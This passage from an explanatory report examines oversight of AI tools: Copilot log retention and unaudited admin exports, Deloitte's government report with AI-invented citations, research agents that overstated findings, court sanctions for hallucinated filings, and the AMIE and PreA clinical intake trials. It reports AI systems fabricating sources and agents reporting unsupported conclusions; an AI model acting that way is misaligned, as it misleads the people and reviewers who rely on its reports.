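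Each stored conversation is also a second copy of whatever Copilot summarised. If a company discovers that too many people could open a restructuring plan and restricts access, the summaries remain in the mailboxes of those who asked for them. The summaries may also become evidence. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, the law firm Redgrave warns that an opponent in a lawsuit could demand every file Copilot consulted for an employee, including those it opened only briefly.

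Microsoft stores file references separately from conversation text, which is a sensible compromise. Most investigations start with who opened what, and an investigator can find that out without reading anyone's conversation. A company could keep the references for longer than the default 180 days and the text for a much shorter time, perhaps 90 days, with a legal hold to preserve the text when a dispute begins. Some complaints would still arrive after the text had been deleted.

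The separation protects employees only if few people can read the text and the log shows when they do. Normally, an administrator needs a special role to read prompts, and some of Microsoft's monitoring tools replace employees' names with pseudonyms. But to help with debugging, Microsoft also lets certain administrators collect up to 30 conversations from the previous 30 days, for up to five people at a time, and read them before sending them on. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *The Open Nature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Diagnostic Logs* (2026), which examined this feature in April, found no audit record of such an export. An administrator could apparently read a colleague's conversations more easily than a trained investigator could, and leave less evidence.

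Redmond (2026), in *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory*, reports that from late October 2026 Microsoft was removing Copilot conversations from older retention policies that also covered Teams chats. Companies still using those policies have to create a new one for Copilot. A company that misses the notice could keep conversations it had promised to delete, or lose ones it had meant to preserve. Retention was also due to extend to Copilot's memories, a feature that a Microsoft (2026) roadmap entry had listed as in development in August.

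Redmond (2026) reports in *New Audit Events Capture User Access to Purview Solutions* that new audit events also record the permission checks made when someone tries to use Purview, Microsoft's compliance portal. These events make it easier to find out who could have searched employees' conversations there. They probably do not cover the diagnostic export, which is in a different portal, the Microsoft 365 admin center. A company that wants to know whether anyone has used the export can add it to the monthly test by exporting the test account's own conversations and looking for an audit entry the next day.

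## Deloitte's report for the Australian government: tracing AI-assisted research to its sources

In late 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte repaid part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that cited nonexistent books and included a made-up quotation from a judge. Its staff had used language models for two small tasks just before delivery. To check the report, a reader needs to know which passage supports each sentence, so a log of opened files, like the one Microsoft keeps for Copilot, would not have been enough.

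### The review and its false references

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) runs software that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, for example by suspending their welfare payments. In December 2024 it hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to check whether the software followed the law. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the corrected final report, concluded that DEWR could not consistently trace the software's more than 370 rules back to legislation. Some of the report's own claims also proved hard to trace to their sources.

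Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report cited a book attributed to a colleague, the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and its title sounded wrong for her field, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. The book did not exist, but the report cited it six times, with different page numbers each time.

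The report also misquoted Amato, a leading case about "robodebt", an earlier automated scheme for raising welfare debts. According to emails released by DEWR, Deloitte misspelled the judge's name, quoted from paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs, and three times gave the reference number of an unrelated migration case.

Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. On 22 August 2025, 49 days after the date on the final report, the Australian Financial Review sent questions to Deloitte and DEWR. The invented book had already appeared in footnote 2 of DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, a shorter document that Deloitte finished on 18 June. Detection therefore took at least 65 days, and it happened only because an outsider happened to know the field.

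### What each reviewer could have caught

Several people had read the footnotes before the questions arrived, and others checked them afterwards:

| Reviewer | What they checked | What the check could find |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's team, before delivery | AI output against source materials, as the firm's policy required | Some of the errors, according to Deloitte |
| DEWR staff, 1 July | Links and page numbers | Broken links, but not an invented book without a link |
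| Chris Rudge, August | Titles in a familiar field | Works that colleagues had never written |
| DEWR staff, after the press questions | Each footnote against web searches | Missing works and wrong details |
| A review under Deloitte's chief risk officer, September | Both documents in full | Wrong citations and errors in the account of the Amato case |

DEWR's check on 1 July produced 12 corrections, nine for broken links and three for page numbers. Staff had until the end of the next day to send further comments. Checking links is a reasonable way to catch typing errors, but a footnote without a link passes that check automatically.

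In the later, much more thorough audit, DEWR staff checked about 140 entries in the final report, marked roughly a third for review, and could not find about 20 of the cited works. But they seem to have compared only bibliographic details, as their table has no column for whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. They also marked two citations of the same study of Dutch social assistance as accurate, although one placed it in a book and the other in a journal.

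Deloitte's accounts of its review are hard to reconcile. On 2 September it told the Department of Finance, which oversees government suppliers, that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with company policy and had missed some errors. Six weeks later, in a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Deloitte did not explain in either letter who did the review or what they compared.

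### Two clerical tasks and a late disclosure

The September letter, which the Department of Finance released, is the most useful account of how the errors arose. Deloitte had asked DEWR for permission to use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the software's code, and DEWR agreed after assessing the proposal. At the end of the project, the team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house assistant, to shorten a summary of the Amato case and complete and format the citations. Deloitte's investigation found that these tools had introduced errors into the citations.

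The approval covered one task, and the team used AI for two more that probably seemed too minor to mention. Asking a model to complete a citation is risky because it can make up a plausible title or page number when one is missing.

On 22 August Deloitte told DEWR that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist asked about the invented quotation. On 8 September DEWR's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, objected that nobody had told the department AI was the cause, according to letters DEWR released. Deloitte had acknowledged that it did not follow its own policy on telling clients about AI.

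Even the eventual disclosure was misleading. According to Deloitte's cover letter, the corrected report of 26 September recorded the code-analysis tool in its methodology section. DEWR had approved that use, and Deloitte did not blame it for the false references, but readers connected the two. Jacobs wrote in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund* that the code analysis had produced the false references. Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that Rudge had concluded that AI had done the core analysis and that nobody could trust the recommendations. A disclosure has to identify both the model and the task it was used for.

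It is still unclear how the invented book attributed to Crawford got into the report. Deloitte replaced it with a real chapter that Crawford co-wrote, from the same publisher and year, so the model may have garbled a genuine citation. But Deloitte used that one chapter, without page numbers, to replace citations to six different page ranges, which would also happen if someone had looked for a suitable source afterwards. In Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, Rudge pointed out that some single false references had been replaced by five or more real ones, which suggested that the original claim had no particular source. The source list that staff put into the tool could settle the question, but Deloitte does not appear to have published it.

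Deloitte and DEWR maintain that the findings stand. They may be right, since the criticism of the software rests mainly on interviews, internal documents and inspection of the code. But outsiders cannot check most of that evidence because Deloitte keeps it on file, so the public footnotes were the only part of the report they could test.

### The price of the errors

DEWR demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract, and CFO Dive reported that Deloitte had paid. The partner responsible was leaving the firm by December, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), but nobody had named that person publicly. The Department of Finance was asking other agencies about Deloitte's work and investigating a possible breach of the supplier code. On 3 February 2026 DEWR replaced the report again "to address identified corrections",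 according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

A year after the first case, Western Australia treated Deloitte more severely. The state had paid A$166,000 for a report on merging three universities. The Guardian found that the report contained hallucinated references and a link with ChatGPT metadata, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*. In one scenario, the report gave the total of A$514 million and A$145 million in costs as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. The state demanded a full refund and suspended Deloitte from most of its contracts for three months, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

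This time Deloitte disclosed in the report that it used generative AI for research, summaries and proofreading. The disclosure gave readers a reason to be careful but did not help them find the errors. Recalculating the totals in a spreadsheet would have revealed the wrong ones.

### Where a research agent can go wrong

Deloitte's staff used AI for parts of a report that people were writing. A deep-research agent does the whole job. It plans the work, searches, reads what it finds, writes and attaches citations. Suppose DEWR asked one whether suspending payments helps people find work:

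| Step | Possible error | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent looks only for benefits and never asks about harm | The list of questions it set itself |
| Search | It misses or skips a study that found no effect | Its queries, the results and which ones it opened |
| Read | It reads only a summary and misses that the study covered people under 25 | A copy of the text it read |
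| Write | "May help some people" becomes "helps people find work" | The passage beside the sentence |
| Cite | It attaches the wrong study or invents one | A comparison of the references with the documents it opened |

An invented source is the easiest of these errors to prevent, because ordinary code can reject any citation to a document the agent did not open. The agent could still misreport a real document, which takes more work to detect.

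In its report, Deloitte cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney to support its recommendation for more modular software. A journalist pointed out that Carney had argued in the article against excessive conditions on welfare. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and said the design it recommended would leave more room for human judgement. A search can confirm that Carney wrote the article, but someone has to read it to judge whether it supports the recommendation.

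### How often the citations fail

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) audited AI search engines and deep-research agents by splitting each answer into statements and recording which sources each statement cited and which sources supported it. Citation accuracy, the share of citations whose source supports the statement, ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. Even at 80%, a report with 140 citations would have 28 that did not support the text.

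Many statements had no support in any of the sources the system listed. Deep-research settings made answers less overconfident, but answers to debate questions remained highly one-sided, as they would if the system had left out contrary sources. The systems date from 2025, and newer ones may cite more accurately. The method remains useful because, unlike DEWR's audit, it checks whether sources support the statements as well as whether they exist.

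Overstated results are harder to catch when the agent also produces the evidence. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing and the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original authors reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

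One reviewer thought the agent had chosen its methods after seeing the results. The other objected that the agent had tested a few signals inside a model, found nothing, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers may have been strict because they had answered the same questions themselves. But a second model and a different agent setup failed in the same ways.

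A reader who saw only the conclusion that no useful signal existed could have been misled even if every citation was correct. To catch such an overstatement, a reader needs the results of every run, including the failed ones.

### A record for each claim

Research assistance therefore needs claim-level provenance, meaning a link from each statement to the passage or result behind it. For the false quotation in the Amato case, the record might have looked like this:

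| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The judge said that decision-makers must have evidence of a debt |
| Source | Court orders of 27 November 2019, with a copy saved when the software read them |
| Passage | Paragraphs 25 and 26 |
| Automatic check | Failed: the saved copy has no such paragraphs |
| Person responsible | Name, decision and date |

The software has to save the copy because sources change. When DEWR's staff audited the footnotes, they noted several web pages that publishers had updated since Deloitte cited them. Without a saved copy, a reviewer cannot tell a false claim from one that was true when the source was cited. Licences may limit how long an organisation can keep copies of articles, and interview notes may be confidential. In those cases the organisation can restrict who sees the copy while recording that it exists.

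Searches and failed attempts need their own record, because a list of sources only shows what the agent used. If the agent searched for harmful effects of payment suspensions, found three studies and cited none, a reviewer should be able to ask why. Experiments need the same kind of record. Kirgis and colleagues released the agents' logs and code along with the expert reviews, so others can check what the agents tried before they reached their conclusions.

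A named person should sign the finished report to confirm something specific, such as "I have read the cited passage for every claim in this section." In both the original and corrected versions of its report, Deloitte warns that it did not try to independently verify academic and other outside sources unless it noted otherwise. This disclaimer may limit legal liability, but a client paying for expert review would reasonably expect the firm to at least check that the sources existed.

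### Courts as enforcers

The clearest penalties for invented citations come from courts. Lawyers sign what they file, opponents have a reason to look up every case, and judges can punish the signer. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) describes Damien Charlotin's database of decisions about filings with invented citations. By late October 2026, a public database of such decisions listed more than 2,000, according to *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* (Ott, 2026). Charlotin counted 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, against 526 in all of 2025, as Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports. In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by the end of October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). These counts include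 only cases that someone noticed, so part of the growth may come from judges and opponents looking harder.

Legal Reader also summarises an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented real cases, and 20% were false quotations. Software that looks up each case and searches its text for each quotation could catch almost three-quarters of these errors without any legal analysis. Misrepresented cases probably make up more than 26% of all errors, because they are harder to notice.

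In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations personally, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). After further false citations, Judge Failla found bad faith and entered a default judgment, so the client lost the case. In October 2026 the court also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Failla objected to the lawyer's refusal to verify the AI's output, not to the use of AI.

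A signature does little for accountability if someone else can add it. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes another New York case, in which a lawyer let other people use the lawyer's login to file papers the lawyer had not read. One brief still contained a line offering "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The magistrate judge treated this as evidence that the lawyer had abandoned a duty that lawyers cannot delegate.

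Enforcement is uneven. In the analysis that Legal Reader cites, 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves, who may not know that a model can invent a case. Penalties for similar errors ranged from a warning to suspension. Recorded fines came to just over $1.15 million, or about $1,000 per case if they cover the 1,100 US cases of 2025 and early 2026. No opponent in court was checking Deloitte's footnotes, so DEWR depended on a volunteer to do it.

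### Does checking cancel out the time saved?

How long it takes to check AI-written research depends on what the reviewer checks, and it doesn't have to take as long as doing the research. Looking up 140 references at three minutes each takes seven hours, which is little work for a A$440,000 contract. If DEWR's staff could not find about one reference in seven, a random sample of 20 had a 95% chance of including at least one of those, and would have taken only an hour to check. Some of the works they could not find may exist, but failing to find even one would have been a good reason to check the rest.

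Checking whether each source supports its claim takes longer. At 15 minutes per reference, 140 references take 35 hours, or about a working week. If the software saves the relevant passage beside each claim, the reviewer can skip most of the searching and might need only a few minutes per reference. A week of checking seems justified for a report that could affect hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, but probably not for an internal memo that nobody will act on, where the reader may only need to open the two or three most important sources.

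The objection is strongest for omissions. To find out whether an agent missed an important study, someone has to search again or already know the field, as Rudge did. Judging original research is even harder, and Kirgis and colleagues relied on reviewers who had worked on the same questions. An organisation that uses an agent because it has no such expert can check whether the sources exist and support the text, but it may have to pay a specialist to find out what is missing.

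## Two trials of AI history-taking before a doctor's visit

In 2025, researchers tested software that took real patients' medical histories before they saw a doctor. At a clinic in Boston, a doctor watched every chat live. At two hospitals in western China, specialists read the software's report just before meeting the patient, and their consultations were more than a quarter shorter. Unlike Deloitte's report, a patient's history normally goes to an expert who can question its source directly. That should make errors easier to catch, as long as the doctor reads the summary and still asks questions, but both trials leave doubts about that.

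### Who could chat with AMIE

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's experimental system for medical conversations. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes its test at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study, and many of the researchers work for Google.

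The study was open to adults who had booked an urgent care visit for a single complaint and who, in the judgement of clinic staff, did not need emergency care. They had to be existing patients, speak English as their main language and have an account on the clinic's online portal. They also needed a computer rather than a phone, because the supervising doctor watched through screen sharing. The researchers excluded patients known to be pregnant. They also excluded patients with mental health complaints, because nobody had tested AMIE on psychiatric problems, even in simulations.

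Patients booked 1,452 urgent care visits at the practice during the study. Of these patients, 114 started a chat and 100 finished. Seven left because of technical problems or departures from the protocol, and five because the system failed. The other two were found during the chat to meet an exclusion criterion, one for pregnancy and one for mental health. Both wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in the clinic's records. Participants were also younger than the practice's usual urgent care patients. People over 60 made more than half of its urgent care visits, while only 39% of participants gave their age as 50 or older.

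Patients typed their answers at home, up to five days before the visit. AMIE took them through five phases:

1. Intake: basic details and the main complaint.
2. History-taking: questions chosen according to the diagnoses AMIE was considering and the information it still lacked.
3. Validation: further questions to separate the possible diagnoses, then a summary for the patient to correct.
4. Assessment: a list of possible diagnoses, marked as tentative, with next steps to raise with the doctor if the patient wanted them.
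5. Wrap-up: any remaining questions, until the patient ended the chat.

AMIE then wrote a summary, and research staff emailed it to the treating doctor with the transcript. AMIE also drafted a management plan covering tests, treatment and follow-up, but the researchers kept this for comparison and showed it to neither the patient nor the doctor. AMIE could not read or write to the patient's medical record, unlike some of the telephone agents hospitals now use routinely.

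### A doctor watching every chat

Seven specialists in internal medicine took turns as supervisor. The supervisor joined each patient on a video call, switched off the camera and microphone, and watched the shared screen. The protocol told supervisors to stop the chat if any of four things happened:

- There was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The interaction with the AI caused the patient significant distress.
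- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
- The patient asked to stop.

As soon as the chat ended, the supervisor talked to the patient on the same call, addressed concerns and corrected any errors or hallucinations. The supervisor also recorded on a form whether a safety stop had occurred and why. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment and read all the transcripts to check that the supervision worked. It then continued without changing the protocol.

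No supervisor stopped a chat. In the first published version, from March 2026, Brodeur and colleagues report that supervisors made remarks to patients on three occasions. One supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had treated the date of a past operation as a future date.

The study appeared in The Lancet on 8 October 2026, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*. The count had risen by then. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports one hallucination and five cases in which a supervisor gave clinical clarification, among the 98 patients who also attended their appointment. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* describes the five as conversations in which supervisors added missing information.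 The reason for the difference is unclear, but the later version may include more of what supervisors said after the chats. By these figures, supervisors corrected or supplemented about one chat in 16, and none of those chats met a stop criterion.

### What no stops in 100 chats can prove

Even with no stops in 100 chats, the true rate could be above zero. If each chat has the same probability *p* of needing a stop, and the chats are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* chats is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which for 100 chats is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 2.95%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of chats.

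The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the practice would have needed more than 40 stops across its 1,452 urgent care visits in about eight months. To lower the upper limit to one in 1,000, the researchers would need about 3,000 chats without a stop.

The 3% upper limit assumes that all 100 patients talked to the same system. After 50 chats, AMIE had become slow, so the team replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers expected very little loss of quality, but the evidence on the second version's safety comes from only about 50 chats, for which the upper limit is about 6%. A hospital that changes models would also have to restart its count, which it can do only if its log records the model version.

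The limit also applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, so the study could not show whether AMIE would recognise one. The patients also knew a doctor was watching. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this probably made them less likely to test AMIE with, for example, claims they had found on the internet.

The corrections are more informative than the stops because there were no stops to count. Six corrections in 98 chats is a rate of 6% (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 13%). At that rate, supervisors would have had something to add or correct in about 90 of the practice's 1,452 visits. Most of these remarks would probably be minor, but one of the three in the first version concerned a possible emergency that a different patient might have had.

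### The right diagnosis, and the better plan

Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 of 98 cases (90%). It was among the first three suggestions in 73 cases and came first in 55, so a reader who looked only at the first suggestion would have had the wrong diagnosis in 43.

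The 90% figure probably overstates AMIE's accuracy somewhat. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list before the visit. The three reviewers did not know what AMIE had suggested, but they relied on records that its list could have influenced. AMIE's accuracy was slightly higher in these 52 cases than in those confirmed by a test, though the difference was not significant. The list's influence could explain the difference, but so could the kind of illness, since doctors often don't order tests for common complaints that go away by themselves, and these may be easier to diagnose.

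A panel of doctors also compared AMIE's work with that of the treating doctors, without knowing which was which. They judged the lists of diagnoses equally good in 67 cases, preferred the doctor's in 18 and preferred AMIE's in 13. The treating doctors' management plans scored better on practicality, where 91 got the top mark compared with 73 of AMIE's, and on cost-effectiveness, where 86 did compared with 66. Differences in the plans' safety and appropriateness were not statistically significant.

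In Google's own account, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) attribute the doctors' advantage to context. AMIE could not read the patient's medical record, examine the patient or see how ill they looked. The doctors could do all three, and in many cases they also had AMIE's transcript. More access might narrow the gap, but the researchers seem right to have kept AMIE's plan from patients and doctors when it had only a chat to work from.

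### PreA in two Chinese hospitals

In China, many patients go straight to a hospital specialist without a referral from a primary care doctor, so the specialist starts with almost no information. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot that questions the patient and writes the missing referral report. Patients, nurses, doctors and community health workers helped design it, and patients can answer by voice or text. Between February and April 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 2,138 patients or their caregivers to one of three groups. They analysed 2,069 of them, who saw 111 specialists in 24 fields.

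| Group | Participants analysed | Before the consultation | Average consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreA alone | 691 | The patient used the chatbot on a phone | 3.14 minutes |
| PreA with staff support | 689 | A medical assistant helped the patient use it | 3.17 minutes |
| No PreA | 689 | The specialist received only the patient's age and sex | 4.41 minutes |

Consultations were 28.7% (about 76 seconds) shorter with PreA alone than without it. The confidence interval runs from 23% to 35%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, compared with four seconds reading a control patient's age and sex. Counting reading time lowers the reduction to about 24%. Patients spent an extra three and a half minutes answering the chatbot, probably while they were waiting anyway.

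Patients who used PreA alone rated communication with the doctor 3.99 out of 5, against 3.44 without it. They knew which group they were in, which may have raised their scores. Specialists rated PreA's reports 3.69 for helpfulness and the control reports 1.73, but the control reports listed only age and sex, so this was a weak comparison. Nobody followed the patients to check whether the shorter consultations led to correct diagnoses.

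The trial shows that patients who could communicate by phone mostly managed PreA without technical help. Tao and colleagues take the similar results with and without staff support as confirmation that PreA can operate autonomously, but the assistants were there to help patients use the software, not to check the medical content. A specialist also saw every patient in all three groups, so the trial does not show that PreA needs no clinical oversight.

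Besides taking histories, PreA wrote reports that offered one to three possible diagnoses, with evidence for and against each, and suggested tests and treatment. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features and 56 named the history. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI intake, note that the trial therefore tested something broader than collecting the patient's main complaint. The trial doesn't show whether doctors saved time because they had fewer questions to ask or because they accepted a suggested diagnosis sooner, which would be more worrying.

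### Watching the chat or reading it later

The AMIE study used live supervision and then gave the treating doctor a summary, while PreA relied on the treating doctor alone. The two checks catch different problems:

| Problem or cost | Supervisor watching live | Treating doctor reading later |
|---|---|---|
| The patient mentions an emergency | Can act at once | May read it days too late |
| The AI tells the patient something false | Can correct it on the same call | Can correct it at the visit, after the patient has believed it for days |
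| The AI never asks about a second complaint | Can notice and ask | Can ask in the consultation |
| The summary leaves out something the patient wrote | Misses it, unless someone also asks them to check the summary | Can find it by reading the transcript or asking the patient |
| Doctor's time | The whole chat and the conversation afterwards | About 15 seconds per report in PreA |

A doctor supervising every PreA chat live would have spent almost three times as long as the specialist saved, because each chat took three and a half minutes and saved the specialist about one and a quarter. A doctor who watched three chats at once would spend about as much time as the specialist saved, but would give each chat less attention. Nurses could watch instead and call a doctor when necessary. The supervisors in Boston also spent time helping patients with passwords and screen sharing, and older patients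 often needed long chats because they typed slowly and took many medicines.

Reading the transcript later takes little effort, but doctors do not always do it. Treating doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they had not had a chance to look at the transcript or summary, partly because staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. When a resident (a doctor in training) saw the patient, the researchers sent the transcript to the resident but not to the senior doctor who oversaw the plan. The senior doctor could therefore share responsibility for a decision without having seen the information behind it.

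Corrections can also get lost between the two checks. The supervisor who corrected the operation date did so while talking with the patient, but the treating doctor received the chat transcript and AMIE's summary. Brodeur and colleagues describe no step for adding the supervisor's corrections to those documents. A clinic that adopts live supervision should add one, or the doctor may read an error that a colleague has already corrected.

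Some arrangements fall between the two. Brodeur and colleagues mention Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan, for which a doctor must rate every reply within 15 minutes. In an earlier simulated study, AMIE collected the history and sent its diagnoses and plan to an overseeing doctor, without giving the patient medical advice. That design could have prevented the one case in Boston that a treating doctor rated as somewhat harmful. According to Libnanews, the doctor feared that seeing lymphoma, a cancer, on the list of possible diagnoses had made the patient anxious. Withholding the list also has a drawback, because doctors said patients arrived better prepared and with clearer questions after chatting with AMIE.

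Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a trial with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, also from Google Research, describes it as ongoing. The trial is larger than the Boston study and, unlike that study, has a comparison group.

Checking only the chats in which the model was unsure, which a clinic might do to save time, would not have worked with AMIE. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed chose outputs for review in roughly this way. But AMIE's stated confidence was no guide to accuracy, because it rose as each chat went on whether its leading diagnosis was right or wrong. Random samples and fixed rules would be safer. A rule could, for instance, send every chat that mentions chest pain to a nurse.

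Urgent symptoms should not wait until the chat ends or the doctor reads it. Sorin and Klang give the example of a patient who describes a rash and then mentions breathlessness that began that morning. They propose that the software alert triage staff before it asks anything more about the rash, and that patients be able to get urgent attention without finishing the interview. The clinic has to decide in advance which answers trigger an alert, who receives it and how. It should also count unnecessary alerts, which staff may learn to ignore.

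### Can a doctor rely on the summary?

The narrowest of these systems produced the most reassuring summaries. *Feasibility, safety and clinician-assessed quality of a large language model-based system* (Pichi) describes its use in a clinic for uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye. Patients scanned a code and filled in a fixed questionnaire, which took a median of 85 seconds. A language model, instructed not to give diagnoses or treatment recommendations, then summarized their answers. Two clinicians checked the summaries for six kinds of unsafe output: an invented diagnosis, an invented medicine, a treatment recommendation, a triage decision, a contradiction of the patient's answers, and unsupported clinical content.

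They found none in 50 summaries, so the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Six of the 50 summaries needed more than minor edits. A doctor reviewed each summary before using it and still took a normal history. In 12 of the 62 eligible visits, the patient did not complete the questionnaire. Five of these patients preferred to talk, four had language difficulties and three had technical problems, so a clinic needs another way to take such patients' histories.

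Pichi's clinicians compared each summary with the questionnaire, so they would not have noticed a symptom that the patient never entered. Sorin and Klang distinguish two ways a concern can get lost, because they need different fixes. The software may never ask about it, or the patient may mention it and the summary may omit it. They cite a study of 100 emergency department notes in which summaries by GPT-4, an older model, left out clinically relevant information in 47% of cases. Those were summaries of doctors' notes, so the rate does not carry over to intake, but the same kind of omission could occur there.

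A summary can also distort the information it includes. In an example from the same review, a patient's "I think this is anxiety" could become "Symptoms caused by anxiety", which makes the patient's guess look like a finding and could discourage the doctor from examining the heart. Asking patients to check the summary helps, but a patient might approve the new wording without noticing the change.

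Better questioning can reduce the gaps. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Google offered 5,960 US adults either a minimally instructed chatbot or one of two structured agents that helped them prepare for a visit. Independent clinicians rated the structured agents' conversations more comprehensive and all three versions similarly safe. These agents prepared the patient, not the doctor. In Boston, the panel rated AMIE's questioning highly but found the past medical history inadequate in two chats, the family history in four and the medication history in one. A medicine missing from the history could matter a great deal if the doctor prescribes another that interacts with it.

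Sorin and Klang propose asking patients separately what they hope to discuss, keeping the answers from the AI, and counting how many patients have a main concern that the AI's summary omits or misdescribes. Neither trial did this. In Boston, the recorded complaint of two patients was not what they wanted to talk about, which suggests that such gaps also exist without AI. The comparison should therefore include ordinary intake by a nurse or a form.

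Even an accurate summary can cause anchoring, the tendency to stay with the first diagnosis that comes to mind or that someone suggests. Some of AMIE's supervisors warned about this. In 25 of the 44 visits where treating doctors had read the transcript or summary, they thought the chat might have changed what they did. A good history is partly meant to change what doctors do, so the figure doesn't separate useful from harmful influence.

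Tao and colleagues tried to measure PreA's influence on specialists. They showed specialists its report on the patient's phone to stop them from pasting its text into their notes. They then trained software to distinguish notes on PreA patients from notes on other patients, and it did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt what PreA wrote.

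PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's note in about 67% of the cases examined, and in most of the rest the note was blank. The specialists had read PreA's report before writing their notes, which makes the agreement weaker evidence of accuracy. It could mean that PreA was right or that the report had persuaded them. If a doctor accepted a wrong diagnosis from the report, the note might not reveal the error.

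A better test compares the final diagnosis with an independent expert's. *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* (Chitla, Cui and Li, 2026) is a registered trial in China that does this. One group of doctors gets no AI content, another a summary, and a third a summary with a drafted diagnosis and plan. The researchers also record whether doctors use, edit or discard the draft. They planned to finish in April 2026 and have posted no results. With about 50 visits per group, the trial could miss a serious effect, since detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% would take about 200.

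Until someone runs a larger trial, doctors can reasonably treat the summary like a medical student's notes, a comparison the doctors in Boston made. They can use it to decide what to ask, but should confirm with the patient anything that would change the treatment, such as the main complaint, when it began, current medicines and allergies. They should also ask whether the patient has something else to discuss. According to Sorin and Klang, an earlier study found that asking about "something else" left fewer concerns unaddressed than doctors' usual practice, without making visits longer.

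A clinic could also show the doctor the history but hold back the suggested diagnoses until the doctor has written down their own. This would reduce anchoring and leave a record of whether the doctor changed their mind after seeing the list. But it would take time, and specialists who valued the suggestions most might resent the delay.

If a patient later complains that a doctor overlooked an allergy, the hospital needs the transcript, the summary as the doctor saw it, any corrections, and the time the doctor opened it. The AMIE researchers kept transcripts and supervisors' forms, but they relied on a survey to learn whether treating doctors had read the summary, and the survey is missing for 38 of the 98 visits. Software could record the opening automatically, which would prove that the doctor had the summary on the screen, though in PreA it was there for an average of only 15 seconds.

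## Telephone agents at Duke and Catholic Health: routing patients and writing to their records

In the Boston and China trials, patients saw a doctor regardless of what the software wrote, but a hospital's telephone agent can determine whether a caller speaks to a nurse. Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina and Catholic Health, a hospital group on Long Island, New York, have both deployed such agents. They have disclosed much more about the calls they diverted from staff than about what happened to the callers.

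### Duke's nurse triage line

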